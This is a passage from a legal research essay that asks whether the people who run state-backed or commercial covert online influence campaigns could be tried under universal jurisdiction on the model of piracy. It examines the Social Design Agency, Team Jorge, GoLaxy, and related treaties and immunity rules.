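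The eleven UN norms are voluntary, and governments agreed in 2025 that norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The passage on covert campaigns concerns only states, so it does not cover a firm that works for a foreign businessman. One norm encourages states to cooperate in prosecuting "terrorist and criminal use of ICTs", but it relies on crimes that other laws define, and the UN cybercrime treaty has no offence that covers a typical campaign.

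Non-binding norms like these have sometimes preceded criminal treaties. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against torture, and nine years later governments turned much of it into the Convention against Torture. A 1992 declaration on enforced disappearance led to a convention in 2006. The working group's 2025 report allows for a similar progression, since governments agreed they could develop further norms while carrying out the existing ones.

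The comparison is less encouraging because the two declarations were close to criminal law from the start. The 1975 declaration defined torture and called on every state to make it a crime in its own law, and the 1992 declaration also called for national offences. The cyber reports do not define a covert information campaign, and governments did not undertake to punish anyone for running one.

A bolder precedent is the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact did not mention individual guilt, yet the Nuremberg tribunal relied on it in 1946 to convict German leaders of waging aggressive war. The defence objected that aggressive war had not been a crime for individuals at the time. The tribunal rejected the objection, but it did so after a world war and Germany's total defeat, and influence operations using false accounts are unlikely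 to lead to similar circumstances. Even after Nuremberg, the AU-EU experts did not include aggression in their 2009 list of crimes generally open to universal jurisdiction.

Further expressions of concern at the Global Mechanism would therefore be weak evidence that states will agree to make covert campaigns a crime. A UN text that defined such campaigns and asked governments to punish those who run them would be much stronger evidence. The closest so far is China's proposed protocol to the cybercrime treaty, which would punish people for spreading false information with AI, whether or not they hid who they were.

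## Campaigns run by or for a state

The UN cyber norms set limits for governments, but criminal courts try individuals. The people who run a government's covert campaigns often work for a private company. A state that wanted to try them under universal jurisdiction, as it can try pirates, would have to address the rule that piracy must be committed for private ends, the rules on when a person's acts count as a state's, and the immunity of officials.

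### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is the Moscow public relations company behind Doppelgänger, the operation that copied European news sites. The Insider (2026), an independent Russian investigative outlet, obtained hacked correspondence between the company's staff and Russia's presidential administration. It reports that in spring 2022 Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, discussed a propaganda campaign in the West with Ilya Gambashidze, the political consultant who heads the company. That summer the Kremlin decided to launch the campaign in five European countries.

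The company's staff invented stories, such as one about President Zelensky buying two luxury yachts, and published them on the copied sites. Among themselves they called their fabricated photographs, videos and documents "augmented reality". In early 2023 they began a second campaign to demoralise Ukraine's army and divide the country's politicians, and forged orders from the defence ministry for it. More recently the company reported to the Kremlin about a website that attacked Armenia's leaders before the June 2026 election, and in Israel it used fake expert organisations. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Doppelgänger's operators had also used its AI models to write comments in five languages and translate articles.

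On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned the SDA and 24 of its employees. The employees include the company's "chief ideologue", Andrey Perla, along with caricaturists, media monitors and a system administrator (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The EU had already sanctioned the company in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, but the new listing falls under rules aimed at operations against the EU itself. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) describes the company and the employees as responsible for actions "on behalf of the Russian Federation". The Council alleged that major SDA operations abroad need Kiriyenko's approval, and that Sofia Zakharova of the presidential administration oversees part of the daily work.

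Governments decide on sanctions listings, and they need much less proof than a court needs to convict. The evidence is still unusually good for a covert campaign, since American prosecutors had already named Kiriyenko in 2024, when they seized web domains they linked to the company.

### What counts as private ends

Article 101 of the law of the sea convention limits piracy to acts committed for private ends. Some lawyers think this excludes only acts done for a state, while others think it also excludes politically motivated acts, whoever commits them. In *When sabotage becomes piracy*, Hartmann considers whether states could treat attacks on undersea cables as piracy and calls the "private ends" requirement arguably the greatest obstacle to doing so. The requirement is at least as great an obstacle for propaganda, because nearly all influence operations are political.

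A US federal appeals court adopted the state-only reading in *Institute of Cetacean Research v. Sea Shepherd* (2013). Sea Shepherd, an American environmental group, had tried to stop Japanese whalers in the Southern Ocean by ramming their ships, throwing containers of acid and dragging reinforced ropes to wreck their propellers. The whalers sued to stop the attacks. The trial judge thought the group's ends were not private because it wanted to protect whales rather than enrich itself. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that "private" is the opposite of "public" and that private ends include moral and philosophical ones. Belgium's highest court had reached a similar result in 1986, when it ruled that Greenpeace's attacks on a Dutch ship that discharged waste at sea were piracy.

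The drafting history supports the political reading. The 1932 Harvard draft was meant to exclude attacks for political ends, including those by unrecognised rebels. The International Law Commission kept the draft's phrase "private ends" in 1956, though it also said that a pirate may act out of hatred or revenge. After the *Achille Lauro* hijacking, governments dealt with political violence at sea through a separate convention, adopted in 1988, rather than through piracy law. The convention has no private ends requirement and imposes a duty to extradite or prosecute.

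| Act | If only state acts are excluded | If political motives are excluded too |
|---|---|---|
| A Somali gang seizes a tanker for ransom | Private ends | Private ends |
| Sea Shepherd rams a whaling ship | Private ends | Not private ends |
| Volunteers secretly run false accounts to help a foreign party they admire | Private ends | Not private ends |
| The SDA copies a newspaper's website with Kremlin approval | Not private ends | Not private ends |

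The state-only reading seems more workable, because otherwise any pirate could escape a piracy charge by claiming a political cause. But only a few courts have addressed the question. If the EU's allegation is true, neither reading helps a prosecutor who wants to treat the SDA's staff like pirates.

Hired staff also pose a difficulty for the political reading. The SDA's system administrator may care only about his salary, while Perla may believe in the cause. If each person's own motive counted, the administrator would be acting for private ends and Perla would not, although both worked on the same campaign. Hartmann argues that the deciding factor is how much control the state has over the crew, and that payment does not settle the matter. That test treats both SDA employees the same way, which is a more sensible result.

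### Two attempts to treat state acts as piracy

Governments have sometimes called the acts of other governments piracy, most seriously in response to submarine warfare. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that forbade submarines to destroy a merchant ship unless the crew and passengers were safe. Anyone in a state's service who broke the rules could be tried "as if for an act of piracy" by any power that found him on its territory, even if he had followed orders.

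A supporter of universal jurisdiction over state campaigns would want almost exactly this, but the treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it. Naval powers restated the rules on submarines in 1930 and 1936 without the clause on piracy. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American and British navies had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. A trial for covert propaganda would raise a similar problem, since the American military ran false accounts of its own during the pandemic.

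The second attempt came during the Spanish Civil War, when submarines, most of them Italian, attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean and no government admitted to sending them. In September 1937 nine governments, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, met at Nyon in Switzerland and agreed that the attacks "should be justly treated as acts of piracy". They ordered their navies to hunt any submarine that attacked a merchant ship unlawfully. The agreement did not name Italy, which soon joined the patrols. The submarine attacks largely stopped.

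The Nyon agreement worked by threatening force. It had no provision for trials, and the participants never had to prove who had sent the submarines. Calling the attackers pirates let the participants act against Italy's submarines without accusing Italy. That tactic is only of limited use against an influence operation, because a court, unlike a navy attacking a submarine, has to identify whom it is acting against.

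When the International Law Commission drafted its piracy articles in the 1950s, it considered the Nyon agreement and concluded that such treaties did not change the principle that only private ships commit piracy. The Soviet Union and its allies disagreed, partly because ships of the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan had seized Soviet bloc vessels. When they joined the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, they declared that its definition of piracy left out acts that international law should cover. Other governments did not take up the objection, and in 1982 they repeated the private ends requirement.

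Horsley (2019), in *State-sponsored Ransomware Through the Lens of Maritime Piracy*, revived the idea for cyberspace, using the example of WannaCry. This attack, linked to North Korea, locked computers in more than 150 countries in 2017 and demanded payment to release them. Horsley compares it with the state-backed raiding of Francis Drake and of the Barbarossa brothers, who served the Ottoman sultan. The comparison describes the conduct well, but it shows the legal difficulty, because a government's licence was what distinguished a privateer from a pirate. It also fits influence operations poorly, because Horsley's definition covers attacks carried out mainly for money, and the SDA did not take money from its readers.

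### When a person's acts count as a state's

Attribution to a state is the legal term for finding that a state is responsible for someone's conduct. The acts of soldiers, police officers and other officials count as the state's because they are acts of its own organs. The main rule for private companies is in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also counts if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own.

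The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had equipped the Contras and helped choose their targets, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses of civilians, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which those abuses took place. The court did attribute the mining of Nicaragua's harbours to the United States, because Latin Americans paid by the United States had laid the mines on the direct instructions of American personnel.

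In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed an easier test, under which a state's overall control of an organised armed group is enough, even if the state did not direct particular operations. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the court did not attribute the genocide at Srebrenica to Serbia because the evidence did not show that it had instructed or effectively controlled the killers. The court did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide.

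These precedents concern armed groups, but the reasoning applies to a propaganda company. Kremlin funding would not be enough by itself to attribute the company's campaigns to Russia. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026), the EU alleges that the presidential administration funded, directed and supervised the SDA's projects. If Kiriyenko had to approve each major operation, the campaigns resemble the mining of the harbours more than the Contras' abuses. The case for attribution would be weaker for a small project that an employee started on his own initiative and that no official saw.

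Storm-1516, the campaign behind the invented stories about Zelensky, shows how a chain of subcontractors can weaken the link to the state. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article on the activist site YAC News that relies largely on official and academic findings, reports that Russian military intelligence paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. The British government later said that this think tank had coordinated support for Storm-1516. The campaign has also hired West African migrants in St Petersburg to appear in its videos. These actors may not know who wrote or paid for the script, and a court that attributed a video to Russia would still have to decide what the actor understood.

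The table sets out what follows as the evidence of state involvement grows.

| What the evidence shows | Acts of the state? | Private ends? | Immunity for official acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm or group acts alone | No | Yes, unless political motives are excluded | No |
| A government pays for the work but does not direct it | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition | Unlikely |
| A government instructs the firm or controls the operation | Yes | No | Possibly for the officials, doubtful for the firm's staff |

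Proof that a state directed a campaign can help another government win allies' support, justify sanctions and bring a legal claim against the sponsor. But it weakens the comparison with piracy, because a court trying the Social Design Agency's staff would have to make findings about the Kremlin.

Hartmann suggests a way around this for undersea cables. When a state denies involvement and nobody can prove its role, other states may treat the attackers as private criminals and prosecute them as pirates. A state that denied sponsoring the attack would have little ground to object. This approach has some appeal and is close to what the governments at Nyon did, but it makes a defendant's guilt depend on how well the sponsor concealed its role. It would also be hard to use against the SDA, whose lawyers could cite the EU's own decision as evidence of the state's role.

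A government that licensed a privateer publicly accepted responsibility for the captain. States that hire contractors for covert influence campaigns issue no such licence, because it would reveal the involvement they want to hide.

### The immunity of officials

If a court accepted that the SDA worked for the Russian state, it would next have to consider the rule that a state's courts may not try certain foreign officials. The International Court of Justice gave its main ruling on this in the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), in which Congo challenged a Belgian warrant for its foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi. A Belgian investigating judge had accused Yerodia of inciting violence against Tutsi in speeches he made in August 1998, before he became minister.

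The International Court of Justice held, by 13 votes to 3, that Belgium had violated the immunity of Congo's foreign minister by issuing and circulating the warrant. A foreign minister must be free to travel and speak for his country, so he has full protection from foreign criminal courts while in office. This protection covers private acts, acts from before he took office, and even alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court did not rule on whether Belgium could have used universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped that argument. Under the judgment, immunity can stop a case even if the prosecuting state has jurisdiction.

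This full protection is called personal immunity, and it clearly covers heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Kiriyenko holds none of these offices. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice found that Djibouti's head of national security and its chief prosecutor had no personal immunity. As a deputy chief of staff, Kiriyenko seems to be in the same position, though he might have temporary protection if another government received him on an official visit.

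Functional immunity covers many more people but fewer acts. It protects officials of any rank for what they did on their state's behalf, and it continues after they leave office. Approving a covert campaign as part of one's job looks like an official act, even if the campaign was dishonest. Kiriyenko and Zakharova would therefore have a good claim to functional immunity in State E, unless the crime were one the immunity does not cover.

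The best-known exception to immunity for official acts came from the Pinochet case. In 1999 most of the British judges reasoned that the Convention against Torture defines torture as an act of officials, so this immunity would leave almost nobody to prosecute. A treaty that made state-run influence campaigns a crime might remove immunity in the same way. But the governments that sponsor these campaigns would have to join it, as Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the torture convention.

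### The list of crimes outside functional immunity

The International Law Commission has been working on immunity since 2007. On 15 May 2026 it adopted 17 draft articles on second reading, the last stage of its work on the text. The most disputed article lists crimes for which functional immunity does not apply. It was article 7 during most of the debate and is article 6 in the final text.

The first version listed genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. The Commission has now added aggression, slavery and the slave trade. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), the Commission earlier considered adding terrorism, human trafficking and piracy but decided against it, because it regarded most such offences as transnational crimes, which states cooperate to punish, and not as crimes under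 international law in the strict sense.

Piracy needs no exception to functional immunity, because a pirate by definition acts for private ends and so has no official act to protect. If governments added influence operations to the list of universal jurisdiction crimes because they resembled piracy, a court could try private operators, but officials would keep their functional immunity. Governments would have to agree separately to remove that immunity, on grounds closer to those for torture.

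The debate over aggression suggests how difficult that would be. The Commission left aggression out in 2022 because a national court would first have to decide that a foreign state had committed it, and because the crime is unusually political. A crime of running a covert campaign for a state would raise the same objections. They can be overcome, since aggression was added to the list after 18 states questioned its exclusion. But covert campaigns have no equivalent of the Nuremberg judgment on aggression or the definition of it in the International Criminal Court's treaty.

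Even the present list has weak support among governments. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, research assistants to the Commission's Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, describes the April vote on the article. It passed by 23 to 4 with 3 abstentions, compared with 21 to 8 with 1 abstention in 2017. Zagaynov counted 54 governments that had commented on the article in the General Assembly's legal committee, of which only 8 said it reflected customary law and 15 said it did not. He opposed the article, so his count comes from an interested party, but even its supporters on the Commission did not agree that it describes existing law.

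Indian, Chinese, Egyptian and Nicaraguan members also objected. The Indian member, Bimal Patel, argued that many of the court cases cited to support the exceptions were decided on the basis of a state's consent, a special treaty or the territory where the crime took place. The Nicaraguan member, Carlos Argüello Gómez, feared that politicised prosecutions would mostly affect officials from developing countries. However, courts in Germany, France, Switzerland and several other countries have denied immunity in cases of grave crimes, and the Commission's special rapporteur, Claudio Grossman, found wide support among governments for some limit of this kind.

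The articles went to the legal committee in October 2026. Maxim Musikhin, who heads the legal department of Russia's foreign ministry, told the committee that officials' immunity has no exceptions, according to *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. He called court decisions to the contrary violations of existing law and warned that breaches of immunity justify retaliation. He also cited a joint declaration on immunity that Russia and China signed this year, and proposed that the Assembly return to the subject in several years. The articles are a draft and bind nobody unless governments turn them into a treaty or their courts adopt them as custom. A court that tried Kiriyenko could expect Moscow to treat the trial itself as unlawful.

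### Whether a contractor's employee has immunity

The SDA's caricaturists and the employee at State E's airport are not officials in the ordinary sense. The Commission's 2022 draft defined a state official as "any individual who represents the State or who exercises State functions". Governments pay people to run false accounts, but a marketing company can do this for any client, so it is hard to describe as a state function. A person may also act under a state's direction without becoming its official, because the rules on attribution determine when the state is responsible for a wrong, not who shares its immunity.

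There is a reasonable argument that if the campaign was the state's own act, a court that punishes the hired writer is indirectly judging the state, which immunity exists to prevent. In *Butters v. Vance* (2000), an American appeals court accepted a similar argument and protected a security company that had followed Saudi Arabia's orders. Later American decisions have given contractors less protection. In 2021 one appeals court refused immunity to consultants whom the Republican fundraiser Elliott Broidy accused of helping Qatar hack his emails and pass them to the press. The State Department had not asked the court to protect them. Another appeals court rejected a claim by NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, that it shared the immunity of its government customers.

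All three were civil lawsuits under American law, so they are only a rough guide to a criminal trial elsewhere. But they suggest that courts are reluctant to let a private firm rely on a government's immunity, especially when the government has not supported the firm's claim.

In *Djibouti v. France*, the International Court of Justice said that a state which claims immunity for its officials' acts takes responsibility for any wrongful act they committed. Fife (2026), in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, reports that the Commission's drafting committee considered writing this into the new articles but left it to the commentary because it raised unsettled questions. If the principle holds, Russia could claim immunity for an SDA employee only by acknowledging the campaign as its own.

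A murder case shows how governments may behave when they face that choice. In 2021 a Berlin court convicted Vadim Krasikov of killing a Chechen exile in a city park and found that Russian state agencies had ordered the murder. Russia denied involvement. The Kremlin said that Krasikov worked for the FSB only after a prisoner exchange returned him to Russia in August 2024. Germany could try him because he had killed someone on its territory, and the finding that he acted for Russia did not prevent his conviction. Officials who commit ordinary crimes such as murder or sabotage on another state's territory generally cannot rely on functional immunity there. That rule helps a state where agents were physically present, but it is unclear whether it would help Germany against someone who copied a German newspaper from an office in Moscow. It does not help a state with no link to the crime.

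The draft articles would also create a practical problem for State E, because they require a state that detains a foreign official to notify the official's state immediately, with enough information for that state to decide whether to claim immunity. If E suspects that the airport employee counts as an official of State B, it would have to tell B. B could then claim him and admit the campaign, or deny knowing him. If B denied knowing him, he would have no immunity, and E's prosecutors could describe him as a private person.

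## Campaigns sold by private firms

State E's prosecutors would have an easier case if no government stood behind the campaign. Many firms sell covert influence to political parties, companies and rich individuals as well as to states. Such a firm resembles a pirate more than a government ministry does, because it works for profit whatever its client's aims, and profit is a private end on any reading of piracy law.

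### Team Jorge

In the summer of 2022, undercover reporters posed as agents for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. The man who pitched to them called himself Jorge. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) identified him as Tal Hanan, a former member of an Israeli special forces bomb disposal unit who ran a registered security company. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

Hanan's group offered false accounts, planted news stories, hacked messages and attacks on opponents' phone lines. Its software, called AIMS, controlled more than 30,000 invented people, some of whom had Amazon accounts as well as social media profiles. By December 2022 the software could also generate text. In one demonstration, Hanan entered a few words about Chad's president, asked for ten hostile tweets and received them 12 seconds later.

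The group's usual asking price for a presidential campaign was 15 million euros, according to *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. For the Chad job, with two months to go, it asked for at least 6 million. In 2015 Hanan had sent a brochure to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, quoting $160,000 for eight weeks of research and preparation, plus $40,000 for travel. That fee covered only the opening phase, so it does not show how much prices rose.

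Hanan also claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns and to have succeeded in 27. Nobody could check these figures, but the reporters confirmed some of his methods. During one call he sent a message from the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, a strategist for the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto, and the recipient still had the message afterwards. The reporters also asked him to spread a rumour that a famous emu had died, then used the rumour's hashtag to trace the accounts that spread it. They linked more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns.

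Several of those campaigns had nothing to do with governments or elections. In 2020 the false accounts promoted Alexander Zingman, a businessman close to the president of Belarus, and some attacked his rival Vitaly Fishman. Zingman's lawyer said his client had never worked with firms that run disinformation campaigns. Other accounts criticised a British health agency while it investigated a laboratory over false Covid test results. The laboratory's owner said it had never heard of Jorge.

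A prosecutor who could prove the Kenyan break-ins could bring ordinary hacking charges, but other firms sell false accounts without any hacking.

### GoLaxy and the Chinese market

GoLaxy is a Beijing technology company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its internal files leaked in 2025, and researchers at Vanderbilt University put them online in Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files total 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), and GoLaxy's client list includes a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese military and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office.

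GoLaxy sold ways to monitor public opinion and to change it. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes how the company used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to create fake personas that could adapt their messages to different audiences. GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of the company.

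Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) shows that GoLaxy is one firm among many. In 2016 China's central government made its offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism. Police, courts, universities and hospitals then bought software to track complaints, and many vendors also sell systems that organise people to post friendly comments. Some of these firms now work on Western platforms, where they cannot censor anyone. Few of their staff write well in the languages used there, but generative AI helps with this.

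Operating abroad is still difficult. GoLaxy gave each fake persona its own device, a stable IP address and a fixed time zone, which made the accounts harder to detect but also harder to create in large numbers. It struggled to create accounts on Facebook and was short of money. Chinese military and intelligence units rarely publish details of their purchases, so the amounts paid by GoLaxy's most sensitive clients are unknown.

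One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, which campaigned against American data centres, probably came from this market. OpenAI judged that the operators worked for a private technology firm with provincial governments as clients. Such firms are formally private, but their foreign campaigns serve the Chinese state, so a trial of their staff would raise much the same questions as a trial of Social Design Agency staff.

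### Agencies that work for any side

Anthropic has found services whose clients are more varied, or at least harder to identify. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed operator who sold what Anthropic called "influence-as-a-service". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds two firms, the French advertising agency LKM Company and the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases and published no prices.

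| Seller | Size | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed operator | More than 100 accounts on X and Facebook | Decided when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| LKM Company | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones with a political slant, in about 20 languages | Little visible response |
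| BBS | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake Malaysian news site | Built the tools that ran the accounts and sorted voters by constituency | No sign of spread beyond its own accounts |

LKM is the clearest example of a seller with no politics of its own. Its network targeted readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. Its articles on Congo usually took the government's side in the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in that conflict might have paid for these articles, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

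BBS sold access to a platform aimed at all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. The operators invented allegations against an opposition politician. They also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, though Anthropic did not establish who wanted them.

These firms fit the piracy model better than any state campaign does, but they have done little demonstrable damage. Anthropic rated the LKM and BBS operations 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Anthropic usually catches campaigns while the operators are still writing the material, which partly explains the low ratings.

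### Privateers and the Paris Declaration

The closest historical parallel to a firm that sells campaigns is the privateer, who depended on a government commission called a letter of marque. *Pirates of the Cyber Seas* (Dwan, Paige and McLaughlin, 2022) recounts that in 1582 the captors of a French raiding party executed almost 400 men who could not show a commission, although they were obviously working for the French crown. Commissions ended when a war did, and many crews then continued as pirates.

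Dwan and colleagues argue that governments licensed raiders partly because they lacked the ships to suppress them and preferred to direct them against rivals. Influence firms can accept similar limits on their targets without a licence. Hanan's brother told the undercover reporters that the group took no work in Israel, none in American party politics and "nothing against Mr. Putin".

Governments ended privateering through the Paris Declaration of 1856, in which seven powers, including Britain, France and Russia, declared that "privateering is, and remains, abolished". Most other maritime states later joined. The declaration created obligations only between governments. It did not make privateering an international crime or require anyone to punish a captain who took a commission from a state outside the agreement.

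The United States never joined the 1856 Paris Declaration, which abolished privateering, and the Confederacy licensed privateers when the American Civil War began in 1861. The Union charged some of them with piracy under its own law, and a Philadelphia jury convicted one, William Smith. The Confederacy then selected captured Union officers to receive the same punishment as the privateers, and the Union treated the privateers as prisoners of war. The threat of retaliation kept the Union from hanging sailors whom another government claimed as its own, even though the Union had a strong link to the crime.

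Dwan and colleagues think "privateer" is the wrong legal label for a state-backed hacker. Privateering was lawful only in a war between states or against rebels whom other states recognised, and the modern law of war has no equivalent of the letter of marque. Their objection is sound and applies even more strongly to peacetime propaganda. The history of privateering still shows how governments closed down a private trade.

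Privateering was simple to abolish because unlicensed robbery at sea was already a crime. A government only had to stop issuing commissions, and a captain who kept raiding became a pirate whom any state could try. Influence for hire has no equivalent underlying crime, so if every government stopped hiring these firms, they could still sell fake accounts to parties and companies, and prosecutors in most countries would have no obvious charge to bring.

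### The mercenary convention

Governments have used a treaty to criminalize a trade in hired violence before. In 1989 the UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries, which took effect in 2001. The convention has one definition of a mercenary for war and another for other situations, and a person must meet every condition in one of the two definitions to qualify.

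| Situation | Purpose of the recruitment | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | To fight in it | He acts mainly for private gain, and a party to the conflict promises him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank. He is not a national or resident of either side, serves in neither side's forces, and is not a soldier whom another state sent on official duty |
| Any other situation | To join a concerted act of violence meant to overthrow a government or undermine a state's constitutional order or territory | He acts mainly for significant private gain. He is not a national or resident of the target state, no state sent him on official duty, and he does not serve in the forces of the state where the act takes place |

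Anyone who recruits, uses, finances or trains mercenaries also commits an offence. Like the hijacking treaty, the convention requires its members to extradite or prosecute, which gives them the power that State E would need.

The employee at E's airport comes close to meeting the definition in the second row. He is a foreigner to State D, no state sent him on official duty, and a secret campaign to swing an election arguably undermines D's constitutional order. His wages might not count as significant gain, but the larger obstacle is that he took part in no act of violence. Removing that condition would make the offence too broad, because it would then cover anyone who is well paid to work against a foreign government's hold on power, including a consultant who openly advises the opposition.

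The convention also shows that a ban on a profitable service may attract little support. Only about forty states have joined, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council has. Some governments wanted to keep hiring foreign fighters, and the conditions in the convention's definition of a mercenary are easy to avoid. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked a similar definition, in a 1977 treaty on the law of war, for being easy to escape.

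Governments that relied on military contractors preferred softer rules. In 2008 Switzerland and the Red Cross led 17 states to agree on the Montreux Document, a non-binding text that sets out existing duties and good practice for dealing with private military companies. More than fifty states now support it, but it creates no crimes and gives courts no new powers.

### The Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process takes the same softer approach to commercial hacking tools, such as the spyware that police and intelligence agencies buy to break into phones. Britain and France launched it in London in February 2024 with other governments, technology companies and advocacy groups. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a voluntary code of practice that calls for accountability, precision, oversight and transparency in how states regulate, buy and use these tools. Israel, home to NSO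 Group and other leading sellers, was not among the original supporters.

Parts of this approach could apply to influence services. Governments could promise not to hire firms that run false accounts abroad, refuse other contracts to firms that do, and publicly name the sellers they identify. They could also limit the work that former intelligence officers may take, which would matter to a group like Hanan's, whose members advertised their backgrounds in the security services. Israeli law already goes further on hacking. According to Andrzejewski, it bans the sale of hacking services for foreign political campaigns.

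Licensing the product would be much harder. A hacking tool breaks into a device without permission, but software that runs false accounts may also run ordinary shop accounts. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator who used the same template for retail advertising and for political posts made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Requiring export licences for such tools would also affect much of the advertising industry.

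A few firms sell both kinds of service, so they already fall partly within the Pall Mall code. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user was building a system to sort people in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty, and had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage.

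The code on hacking tools also depends on governments admitting what they use, which they may not do for influence operations. Police forces admit that they use spyware and can defend it by pointing to a judge's warrant, so governments can discuss what responsible use looks like. No government openly defends running false accounts in another country's election. A promise not to buy such services would be easy to write, but governments that secretly buy them could still sign it. In any case, a code of practice would not allow State E to try anyone.

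### When the client is a government

Private firms may be a poor target for universal jurisdiction if their main clients are states. Governments have the most money and the most lasting reasons to interfere abroad, and GoLaxy's client list suggests that they account for much of the Chinese market. A defendant could claim to have acted for a state, which would raise the arguments about private ends and immunity again. That state could also retaliate, as the Confederacy threatened to do. A law limited to purely private campaigns might then apply only to small operators with few readers.

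There is a private market for influence campaigns. Team Jorge's accounts took sides in business feuds, and nobody has shown that a state paid for LKM's articles. A court that tried the people behind such campaigns would not have to judge a foreign government. Firms that sell to several governments are a mixed case. Hanan claimed to have sold the AIMS software to the intelligence services of more than ten countries. If that is true, each buyer may be responsible for the campaigns it ran, but building and selling the software was Team Jorge's own business, and no single government could easily claim it as an official act.

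The mercenary convention suggests another answer, because it was written with state clients in mind. A foreigner hired by a government can still be a mercenary under its definition, unless a state sent him on official duty. A treaty on influence for hire could make the same distinction, so that a contractor could not defend himself merely by naming his customer. The treaty would settle the legal point only for the states that joined it.

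Often nobody will know who the client was. Jean-Pierre Duthion, a French lobbyist linked to a story Hanan boasted of placing on television, told reporters that such orders pass through intermediaries who do not know the final client. If prosecutors had to prove that no state was involved, they would lose most cases. They would do better if the law presumed that a commercial firm acts for itself unless the defence produces evidence of a state's role. In *Holmes*, American judges similarly left it to the prisoners to prove their ship's nationality.

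That rule would make more trials possible, but it would not show that State E should hold them. LKM is a French company, BBS is Turkish and Hanan worked from an office in Israel, so at least one state already has an ordinary claim to jurisdiction in each case. State E's help would matter only if the states with ordinary claims had no suitable law or did not want to use it.

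## Place, arrest and proof

Several American law review articles propose universal jurisdiction for online crime because the states with ordinary claims to jurisdiction often do nothing. They compare the internet with the high seas, but the staff of an influence operation are not caught the way pirates are. Navies usually catch pirates in waters no state governs, close to the ship they attacked and with their weapons still in the boat.

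### Cyberspace as the modern high seas

Parker's *Piracy on the Internet High Seas* makes the argument most fully. Parker points out that countries share the internet as they share the oceans, and that no government can close it off without enormous effort. Even in China many people get around the censors. A criminal can do damage in a country and be gone before its police notice. Parker thinks this threatens the authority of states. On one reading of history, states treated pirates as everyone's enemies because piracy posed the same threat. If any state could try such a criminal, he would risk arrest whenever he left his safe haven. Parker would prefer to let the offender's home state act first and to bring in others only if it failed to.

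Rho (2007), in *Blackbeards of the Twenty-First Century*, adds that police cannot patrol cyberspace in the ordinary sense, since an officer watching an attack would see only a person at a computer. Stahl (2011), in *The Uncharted Waters of Cyberspace*, proposes a treaty modelled on the law of the sea, with an agency to record attacks as the International Maritime Organization records piracy. He also favours an international court with a duty to prosecute.

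The comparison is fair for policing, because a firm in Moscow can reach voters in twenty countries whose police cannot enter its office.

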